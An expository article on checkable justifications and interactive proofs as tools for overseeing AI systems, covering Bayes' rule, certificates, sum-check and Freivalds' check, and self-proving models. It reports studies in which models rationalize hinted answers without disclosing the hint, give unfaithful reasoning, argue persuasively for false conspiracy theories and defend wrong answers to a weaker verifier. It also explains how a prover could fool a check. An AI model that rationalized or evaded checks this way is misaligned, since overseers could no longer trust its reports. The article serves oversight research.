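# Checkable justifications as a defense against persuasive rationalization

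## What makes a justification checkable

A checkable justification is a set of reasons that someone can test without trusting the person or machine that offers them. Mathematical proofs are the oldest example. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because people increasingly have to approve or reject the work of systems with more expertise than they have. A large language model that recommends a medical treatment can also supply a page of reasons, but reading the page is not enough to oversee the model, because it could often have written an equally convincing page for the opposite recommendation.

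### When a good case is no evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) illustrates the problem with a parable. One of two sealed boxes holds a diamond, and various unreliable signs suggest which. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. Nothing written in that space can change how often a conclusion chosen by the highest bid is true. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes first and writes the conclusion last. The inquirer may end up with nearly the same words, but they depend on the signs, which in turn depend on where the diamond is.

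Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let "case" stand for the event that the system produces a case its overseer finds convincing. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{case})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{case}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{case}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the overseer starts out 70% sure that a decision is right, perhaps because of the system's record, which gives odds of 7 to 3. If the system would have produced an equally convincing case for a wrong decision, the last fraction is 1, and the overseer should stay at 70% however good the case is. If 90% of right decisions and 80% of wrong ones come with convincing cases, a convincing case raises the probability only to 72%. Now suppose the overseer runs a check instead of just reading the case, and 95% of true claims pass it but only 5% of false ones do. The fraction becomes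 19, the odds become 133 to 3, and a decision that passes is about 98% likely to be right.

Yudkowsky warned against using the parable as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. The warning applies here because the premise that a system argues equally well for both sides is a factual claim about that system and its readers. It could be false if, for example, true claims have better arguments and readers notice.

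The evidence so far is only partly reassuring. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had each of them discuss it with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Although an automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false, participants rated the arguments for them as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84).

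Arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes of mind than arguing for one. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories. In a later round, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, while three other leading models complied. So developers can shift the fraction in Bayes' rule in favor of the truth, but an overseer who does not know whether they have done so, or whether the shift has lasted, cannot tell by reading the arguments. Fact-checking did reveal a usable difference, since 26.5% of the first model's claims were plainly false when it argued for a theory and 11.8% when it argued against one, but readers had no way to find that out in the middle of a conversation.

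The model in that experiment was assigned a side, but models sometimes argue for contradictory answers without being assigned one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned from their hemispheres and correctly answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered No. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Such contradictions were uncommon in the 2024 and 2025 models the team tested, ranging from 0.04% to about 13% of question pairs. The team did not determine whether models settled on an answer before reasoning or the wording led them to recall different facts. In either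 case, a reader who sees only one of the two responses has little basis for judging the reasoning.

### Justification, rationalization and causal explanation

People use the word "reasons" for three things that should be distinguished. A *justification* is a set of reasons offered to show that a claim or decision is right, whether or not those reasons produced it. A *causal explanation* is an account of what did produce it. A *rationalization* is a justification that someone constructs for a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds.

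The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but the government's real motive is that several of its members hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The shares explain the tax, but its effect on obesity may still justify it. A voter needs the justification to decide whether to support this tax, and would do well to learn about the shares before deciding whether to trust this government with the next one.

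Papers differ on whether a justification must explain how a decision was made. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats the explanation of a decision as one part of its justification. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey definition under which a justification gives reasons why a decision is a good one and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". The second definition suits language models better, because the reasoning they write may not show how they reached an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. The models often switched to the hinted answer and then argued for it on its merits without mentioning the hint. A classifier that read the models' internal activations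 before they wrote any reasoning could predict the switch about as well as another language model could detect it from the full text.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe Dana, who receives a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in change from a newspaper seller. She keeps it, telling herself that the man is a fool, that his papers have been wet lately and that everyone does the same. Two questions help show whether she is rationalizing: If these reasons had not been available, would she have stayed as confident and looked for others? And if she had not wanted the money, would she have found the reasons good enough? Schwitzgebel and Ellis use the word only for people who at least half believe what they are saying, which excludes plain liars; the broader definition above includes them. They also point out that a rationalizer sometimes finds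 excellent reasons, so rationalization is not the same as bad reasoning. Showing that someone is rationalizing therefore doesn't refute their conclusion, just as showing that they are sincere doesn't support it.

An overseer can investigate causes, as the classifier does, or test the reasons given. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued for testing the reasons. They held that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a single piece of advice only to the extent that it helps them verify the advice, and that whether it faithfully reports the machine's reasoning is "largely irrelevant" to that decision. They acknowledged that a faithful report may help with other tasks, such as predicting how the system will handle new cases. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call the goal "verifiability without transparency":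 the user relies on checks to decide, without looking inside the model.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

The terms for such checks come from the theory of computation. A *prover* is a capable but untrusted party that makes a claim and supports it. A *verifier* is a weaker party, human or machine, that checks the support and accepts or rejects the claim. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave the prover the incentives of the clever arguer, so it tries to get the verifier to give a particular answer whether or not that answer is correct. The prover's messages can then help the verifier only to the extent that the verifier can confirm them independently.

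A prover can justify the claim that 91 is not a prime number by writing 91 = 7 × 13. The verifier confirms that both factors are whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them, gets 91, and accepts the claim. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, a written object that a fixed procedure can check and that exists only if the claim is true. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims when an honest prover supports them. This procedure is complete because every whole number above 1 that is not prime is the product of two such factors. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims, with high probability, whatever the prover says. The procedure is also sound, because a prime number such as 97 has no such pair of factors for a prover to supply.

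The prover's motives don't affect whether the certificate is valid. The prover may have wanted 91 to be composite, guessed that it was, or decided so before looking for factors, but 7 × 13 is still 91. A rationalization therefore doesn't weaken this claim if it takes the form of a certificate.

An argument for the false claim that 91 is prime can consist entirely of true statements. The number is odd, so 2 does not divide it. Its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not divide it. It ends in neither 0 nor 5, so 5 does not divide it. Each step is easy to follow, the author might well believe the conclusion, and a reader in a hurry would probably accept it. But the argument never checks 7, which does divide 91. Arguments about much more important matters can also mislead by giving true reasons and leaving out the decisive one.

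Certificates can be one-sided, in that a failed certificate doesn't show that the claim is false. If a prover offers 7 × 14 as a factorization of 97, the verifier learns that this factorization is wrong, but not whether 97 is prime. Fok and Weld make the same observation about mazes. A path to the exit shows at a glance that a way out exists, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't show whether some other path reaches the exit.

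Programmers have used checkable justifications for decades. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes "certifying algorithms", which return each answer with a witness, or evidence that this particular answer is correct. A separate program, simple enough to inspect, then accepts or rejects the witness. The user has to trust this checker, but not the complicated program that produced the answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) addresses the remaining need for trust by proving the checkers correct.

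### Checkable by degrees

Most checks are less exact than checking a multiplication, so completeness and soundness become rates, which affect an overseer's conclusion in different ways. The table starts from the same 70% and shows the probability an overseer should reach.

| True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
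| 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 99% | 5% | 98% | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 99.6% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |

Better completeness barely changes how likely a passing claim is to be true, but it makes a failure stronger evidence that the claim is false. To have more confidence in the claims that pass, the overseer needs better soundness. The last two rows show how a check becomes less reliable as authors learn to get around it. A check might let through only 5% of ordinary mistakes, but an author who has studied it can get 60% of false claims past it, and a claim that passes is then 79% likely to be true. Once false claims pass as often as true ones, the check is no better than a persuasive essay, because passing it is no longer evidence that a claim is true.

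A justification is checkable to the degree that a false claim is unlikely to pass a check, however skilled its author. Being understandable, detailed or sincere is not enough to meet this standard. An understandable argument can be wrong in a way that readers miss, and explanations sometimes make readers less accurate by persuading them to accept a system's errors. Detail is no safeguard, since the conversations about conspiracy theories contained about 35 claims each. Sincerity is a fact about the author, so it does not make a false claim easier to detect.

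Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule to show how a weak check can still provide evidence. Suppose a schedule must meet 20 requirements about speakers and rooms, and it breaks exactly one. An organizer who checks one requirement at random against the records will pass this schedule 95% of the time. If good schedules always pass, a pass raises the organizer's confidence that a schedule is good from 70% to 71%. Checking ten different requirements at random catches the conflict half the time, and a pass then raises confidence from 70% to 82%. Checking all 20 settles whether the schedule is good. The organizer must choose which requirements to check, and must do so after the schedule is fixed. If the prover chooses, it can show the 19 satisfied requirements, and the organizer learns nothing.

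"However skilled" can also be a stronger or weaker requirement. Zhang and colleagues want a limit on false passes that holds whatever strategy the model uses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, set a weaker requirement because their verifiers are neural networks, which can't be expected to be perfect. They define soundness against dishonest provers of the same model family as the honest one, and in practice test it against a limited set of attacks. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it gives little evidence of how the verifier would fare against a much stronger model.

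Their formal definition also requires the honest prover to be right every time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) drops that requirement, which is sensible because a model can get some problems wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs on others. Checkability means that a model's errors will be visible, however many it makes.

Proposals for meeting the criterion are of three kinds. Kirchner and colleagues train models for *legibility*, which is how reliably a reader can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by reading them. Interactive protocols let the verifier question the prover, and the best of them have theorems behind them. For example, *soundness* in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. Formal certificates state the reasons in a language precise enough for a proof assistant, a program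 such as Lean, to check every step.

How useful checkable justifications are for oversight depends first on how much of a real decision people can put into checkable form. The factors 7 and 13 fully prove that 91 is not prime. But a hospital's decision to close a ward rests on forecasts and value judgements as well as arithmetic, and a certificate for the arithmetic leaves the rest as uncertain as before. Their usefulness also depends on how much time checking takes and how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to be checkable, a loss known as the legibility tax.

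## How interactive proofs let a weak verifier question a strong prover

Anyone can check a certificate such as 91 = 7 × 13 without speaking to its author. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrasted proofs "written down in a book" with proofs "explained in class", where listeners can stop the lecturer and ask questions. They defined an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little time and a supply of random coin tosses. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, so the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses and doesn't need to know anything about the prover.

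One example of an interactive proof uses squares in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 7, the squares of the numbers 1 to 6 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a random number *z* from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover the remainder of *z*², and on tails the remainder of 3*z*². The prover has to say which way the coin fell.

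If the claim is true, a powerful prover can easily do this, because 3 times a square is never a square. With *z* = 2, it receives 4 on heads and 5 on tails. If it had made the same claim about 2, which is a square, it would receive a random square either way and could only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier has to keep the coin flip secret, because a prover who saw it could just report it.

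The verifier could settle the case of 7 without help. But in 1985 mathematicians knew no efficient way to recognize squares modulo a large number that nobody had factored, and even with such a modulus the verifier's part of the protocol takes only a few multiplications per round. The prover convinces the verifier by giving answers that it could hardly have given if the claim were false, without offering anything that looks like a reason.

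### What IP = PSPACE means

For some years it was unclear whether questioning added much to written proofs. The chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course on complexity theory, includes discouraging results from 1987. On 13 December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced interactive proofs for a large family of counting problems, and on 26 December Adi Shamir went further. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the claims a fast verifier can check by random questioning (IP) are exactly those a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). Here "fast" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

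Suppose a prover claims that the first player in a board game can force a win within 40 moves. A computer can test the claim with little memory by following one line of play at a time, but this may take longer than the age of the universe. A written proof would have to give a reply to every move the opponent might make, and if the opponent has ten options at each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ lines of play. By Shamir's theorem, the prover can instead convince the verifier through a conversation short enough for the verifier to finish.

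Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, describe the result in terms of such games: a verifier who asks random questions can achieve as much as a clever opponent. In the game itself, a clever opponent refutes a false claim of a forced win by finding the right moves, which random moves would almost always miss. The proof first turns the game into arithmetic, where random questions do find the flaw in a false claim.

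The theorem places no limit on the prover's work. A claim can have an interactive proof that no real machine could ever supply.

### The sum-check protocol

Much of the work in these proofs falls to the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm the total of an enormous number of terms by evaluating a formula at a single point. A small case shows every step. Let

$$g(x,y)=x+2xy$$

and let the claim be that the values of *g* add up to 4 when *x* and *y* each range over 0 and 1. The claim is true, because the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. All arithmetic is modulo 101. Since 101 is prime, two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible inputs.

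**Round 1.** The prover leaves *x* open, adds up over *y*, and sends the resulting line:

$$s_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=X+3X=4X$$

The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. Since *s*₁(10) = 40, the prover must now show that *g*(10,0) + *g*(10,1) = 40.

**Round 2.** The prover sends

$$s_2(Y)=g(10,Y)=10+20Y$$

The verifier checks that 10 + 30 = 40 and draws another random number, say 7. At 7, the line gives 150, which leaves remainder 49. The verifier computes *g*(10,7) itself, also gets 49, and accepts.

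Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send the true line 4*X*, because 0 + 4 is not 5. It might send 5*X*, which passes the check because 0 + 5 = 5. But 5*X* and 4*X* agree only at *X* = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the verifier will accept the false claim. If the verifier draws 10, the prover has to defend a total of 50 where the true total is 40, so it needs another false line. It might send 10 + 30*Y*, which passes because 10 + 40 = 50 and agrees with the true line only at *Y* = 0. If the verifier then draws 7, the false line gives 220, which is 18 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the true value as 49, so it rejects the claim.

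No other false line gives the prover a better chance, since each agrees with the true one at no more than one point. The prover gets one such chance in each of the two rounds, so it escapes detection with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%.

The prover must send its line before the verifier draws a number. If the prover knew that the verifier would draw 10, it could send the line 59 + 89*X*. This passes the first check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 59 + 148 = 207, which leaves remainder 5, and at *X* = 10 it gives the true value, 40. The verifier must also draw from a wide range. Although the sum involves only 0 and 1, a verifier who drew only from those two numbers would let a cheating prover escape three times in four.

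For a sum over *n* variables the protocol takes *n* rounds. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that the verifier always accepts a true sum from an honest prover, and accepts a false one with probability at most

$$\frac{n\cdot \deg(g)}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

where deg(*g*) is the degree of the formula and |𝔽| is the number of values available, here 101. The term 2*xy* has total degree 2, which gives 4/101. They note that the highest degree in any single variable can take the place of the total degree, and that gives the tighter 2/101. With a prime near two billion, the same cheat would succeed about once in a billion attempts. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

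Errors in earlier proof systems were a good reason to have a computer check the theorem. Those that Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list include a paper that understated the probability of cheating and a flaw in published setup data that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. A soundness theorem offers no protection if its proof is wrong or the software doesn't follow it.

A simple translation turns logical claims into sums. The statement "*x* and not *y*" becomes *x*(1 − *y*), which is 1 when the statement holds and 0 otherwise. Adding up such a formula over all inputs counts the ways to satisfy it. If the modulus is large enough, a prover who proves that this count is zero has shown that no input satisfies the conditions. This goes beyond a factorization or a path through a maze, which can only show that something exists.

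### Spreading an error

Random questions are not enough by themselves, because an error may be visible in only one place. The conference schedule breaks just one of its 20 requirements. An organizer who draws requirements at random from the full list each time needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, far more work than checking all 20. Without repeats, the organizer still has to check 19 for the same chance, only one fewer than the full list.

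Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much better kind of random check in 1977, and Zhang and colleagues use it as an example. A prover claims that the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) *A* and *B* is *C*. The verifier picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, and compares them. Suppose the prover has one entry wrong:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

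The last entry of *C* should be 50. If *t* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Bt*) is (41, 93) but *Ct* is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. If *t* is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the verifier misses it. In general, each wrong entry in *C* is multiplied by one element of *t*. If the other elements stay fixed, changing that element from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, so the two can't be equal in both cases. A round therefore catches a false product at least half the time, however large the matrices and however few the errors. After five rounds, a false product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing.

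Good protocols spread a single error so that most of the possible checks would reveal it. If the claimed product of two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns has one wrong entry, recomputing a random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A round of Freivalds' check finds it at least half the time and takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices the ordinary way. In the sum-check protocol, a wrong total forces the prover to send a wrong line, which is wrong at at least 100 of the 101 points.

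Results from 1992 show that any formal mathematical proof can, in principle, be rewritten so that a few random queries will almost certainly expose an error. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) borrows an illustration from the writer Mordechai Rorvig, in which a million computer scientists share a dinner and one wants to check the bill. The same method works for a bill of any length. Rewriting the bill or proof is the computationally demanding part, which mostly limited the working systems surveyed in the report to small computations.

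In some false claims, the errors are spread out from the start. Suppose a developer reports how often its model gives harmful answers, and an auditor wants to catch an understatement of one percentage point. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple protocol in which the developer scores a large random sample of answers and the auditor rescores a few of them. A reliable estimate at that precision takes on the order of 10,000 scores. But to shift the average by one point, the developer has to falsify one score in a hundred, and 300 random rescorings would catch at least one false score 95% of the time. Spot checks work here because the developer needs many false scores to change the average, whereas a single conflict is enough to make a claim about a schedule false.

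The savings shrink when people do the scoring, because an auditor cannot tell an honest disagreement from a lie. Couteau and colleagues give a second protocol that tolerates some disagreement, but it can catch only errors more than twice as large as the average mismatch between the two sides' scores. If the scorers disagree on 3% of answers, the auditor can't use it to catch an understatement of less than six percentage points.

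### When the verifier makes mistakes

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption because their verifier is a person questioning a language model. In each round, the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, which is 1/2 for Freivalds' check and 19/20 for the schedule. When the claim is true, an honest model answers adequately with probability at least *a*.

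In the worst case every human slip lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the person accepts only after *n* passed checks and the three numbers stay the same throughout, then

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})\le\bigl[1-c(1-q)\bigr]^n,\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})\ge(ac)^n$$

Extra rounds make the verifier less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one, since each round is another chance for a bad answer or a misread figure to cause a rejection. The table applies the formulas to Freivalds' check with *c* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.99.

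| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 94% |
| 3 | 14% | 83% |
| 5 | 4% | 74% |
| 6 | 2% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 54% |

An organization that wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 70% of true ones can guarantee both only with five rounds. If it wants to accept 80% of true claims, no number of rounds will guarantee both, so it has to make the checks easier or more revealing.

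The person doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/[1 − *c*(1 − *q*)], about 1.9 in this example. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. To limit false acceptance to 5%, the person accepts when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, because the possible gain from each check is at most enough to offset the risk of failing it. A gambler at a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, and for the same reason a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This holds even if the model adapts its strategy to the questions.

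However, the 5% chance of accepting a false claim applies to each claim separately. If the model revises a rejected answer and the review starts again, a new false claim has another 5% chance of getting through. Over ten false claims in succession, the chance that at least one gets through could be about 40%.

The person can also pursue suspicions, as long as each round has a fixed probability of using a random check instead. Only the random part counts as guaranteed evidence, so reviews can become very long. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who executes 90% of checks correctly. Reaching a score of 20 takes 332 passes even if every question is random, and 1,663 if only one in five is. A person making that many checks would almost certainly make a mistake, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about accepting a good schedule.

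Splitting a large check into small ones helps when the small ones are sufficiently easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20 × 20 matrices with the same total effort, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact method, but in their model a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the limit on false acceptance is 6.2%, which is above the target. Five rounds of Freivalds' check meet both targets, with rates of 3.3% for false claims and 91.1% for true ones. Four rounds would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones.

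That result depends on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. The direct multiplication also meets both targets when Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed mental load. Nobody has measured these loads, and no people took part in the study. Measuring them would be difficult because *c* has to hold at every point in a review, even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse, and an average success rate among ordinary users doesn't establish that.

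Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model, acting as verifier, could accept, reject or challenge the first model's answer. They checked whether answers accepted without revision were more often correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the results were encouraging for two of three pairs of models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For a pair of Gemini models, they were 97.3% and 90.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

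On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test than GPQA, Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. If an overseer was 70% sure of an answer and learned that Haiku had accepted it, their confidence should have risen to about 91% on GPQA but fallen to 64% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong first answers on each test. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better, accepting 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

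In another test on GPQA, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6% of these defenses, and 9% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates are low, but they cover only two ways of cheating. The theorems don't apply to the simulated verifiers, which chose their own questions instead of following prescribed checks and kept no score. Haiku's results suggest that such questioning works only when the verifier has enough knowledge of the subject.

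### Training models to prove their answers

Even with a perfect verifier, a model has to be able to produce proofs. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train what they call self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. People write that program by hand and prove it sound. (The prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues and of Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier as well, and so lack this guarantee.)

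Soundness belongs to the verifier: on any question, and from any model, a wrong answer passes with probability at most *s*. The model's own success is an average. Amit and colleagues define its *verifiability* as the probability that it convinces the verifier on a question drawn from a particular distribution:

$$\text{verifiability}=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}\bigl[V\text{ accepts }(x,y)\bigr]$$

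Here *μ* is the distribution of questions, *P* is the model and *V* is the verifier. A model with verifiability *β* answers correctly with probability at least *β* − *s*. On unfamiliar questions it may fail to prove its answers, which makes it less useful but doesn't make the answers the verifier accepts less reliable. Ordinary benchmark accuracy doesn't give users this assurance, because they can't tell from a score of 90% whether a particular answer is among the 10% that are wrong.

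Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model tries to prove its own answers, and training reinforces the attempts that the verifier accepts. The second method requires no recorded proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. They show that transcript learning converges under simplifying assumptions that large neural networks do not generally satisfy, and they leave open whether the reinforcement method converges.

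Their experiment used a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 91 and 35 the answer is 7, and the proof is the pair of numbers 2 and −5, because

$$2\times 91-5\times 35=7$$

The verifier confirms that 7 divides both 91 and 35 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 7 and cannot be larger than 7. No proof exists for a wrong answer, so *s* is zero.

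| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. But after plain transcript learning, the model got 98.8% of answers right and could prove only 60.3%, so a user who insisted on proof would have had to discard more than a third of its correct answers. Training with verifier feedback helped, but slowly, over about four million iterations. Showing the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding such proofs, worked far better and took only 100,000 iterations. The model also proved answers that needed more steps than its training examples had shown,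 so it had learned to do more than copy out the first few steps.

The task is tiny, and Euclid's algorithm solves it without learning. The experiment shows that a network can learn to supply proofs along with answers, but gives little idea of the resources harder tasks would require. Each ability also needed its own model. Amit and colleagues point out that developers have since widely adopted a form of their second method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In many uses, the reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored correct one. That can improve a model in training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer to compare against.

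Training on recorded proofs needs an honest prover that runs in a reasonable time. Amit and colleagues cite protocols that achieve this for large classes of computation, with a polynomial-time prover and a much faster verifier. They also suggest generating a proof first and then constructing a question that it answers, though a model may then learn the generator's patterns instead of the subject. All of this requires a formal definition of the correct answer, from which someone can write the verifier. Greatest common divisors have such a definition, but for a question such as whether a summary is fair to its source, the nearest substitute is a person's judgement.

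## Proofs that rest on human judgement, and debate between two provers

Judging whether a summary is fair to its source can be one small step in a long computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. The procedure for reaching a verdict may be definite, with an expert answering certain questions about each page and a fixed rule combining the answers. Theorists treat the expert as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings a proof cannot use, because nobody can write down a formula for how the expert decides between yes and no. A database the size of the web is also an oracle if the verifier can only look up entries.

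### Why the classical theorems stop working

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier computes *g*(10,7) itself. Human judgements don't supply a value at a point like (10,7). Suppose a lawyer judges whether contract clauses are fair, and two features describe each clause: whether it limits the seller's liability (*x*) and whether it lets the buyer cancel (*y*), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lawyer can judge a clause with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, but no clause has *x* = 10 and *y* = 7. A formula can match the lawyer's verdicts on the four real combinations and have a value at (10,7), but computing that value takes all four verdicts. With 30 features it takes more than a billion, so the verifier would have to collect every judgement the protocol was meant to avoid. The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it.

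A theorem about proofs *relativizes* if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation all have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. With an oracle that gives random answers, some claims that a computer can settle with modest memory have no interactive proof that a fast verifier could check. Guan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The rule matters less for questions with a complete formal definition, such as greatest common divisors, because they involve no oracle.

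No protocol with a single prover can be efficient for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions about a contract and approves it only if every answer is yes. The answers follow no pattern, and exactly one is no. A dishonest prover claims that all 1,000 are yes. A verifier who asks the oracle *m* of the questions finds the lie with probability *m*/1,000, so the verifier needs to ask 950 questions for a 95% chance of finding it. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because it replies as it would if all the answers were yes. Freivalds' check could spread a single error because multiplication relates each entry of the result to many others, but these answers are unrelated to one another. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general result of this kind in 2025.

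### Spot checks on robust decisions

Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate*, got around the impossibility by narrowing the class of computations. A computation is *robust* to a fraction *ε* of errors if its result stays the same whenever at most that fraction of the oracle's answers change. A prover who claims a wrong result for such a computation has to falsify more than a fraction *ε* of the answers, and a random sample is likely to include one of them:

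$$P(\text{no false answer among }k\text{ checks})\le(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If a result can be wrong only when more than 5% of the judgements are false, 59 random checks catch a wrong result at least 95% of the time, because the probability of missing every false judgement is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of judgements, so 59 checks are enough for a thousand judgements or a million. They were more work than checking all 20 requirements of the conference schedule, but they are only 0.006% of the work of checking a million judgements. The number of checks depends heavily on the fraction that must be false, however. If falsifying just over 0.1% of the judgements can change the result, the verifier needs 2,995 checks for the same confidence.

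As in the sum-check protocol, the prover has to commit to its answers before the verifier makes its random choice. A million answers are too many to send, so the prover sends a shorter commitment to them.

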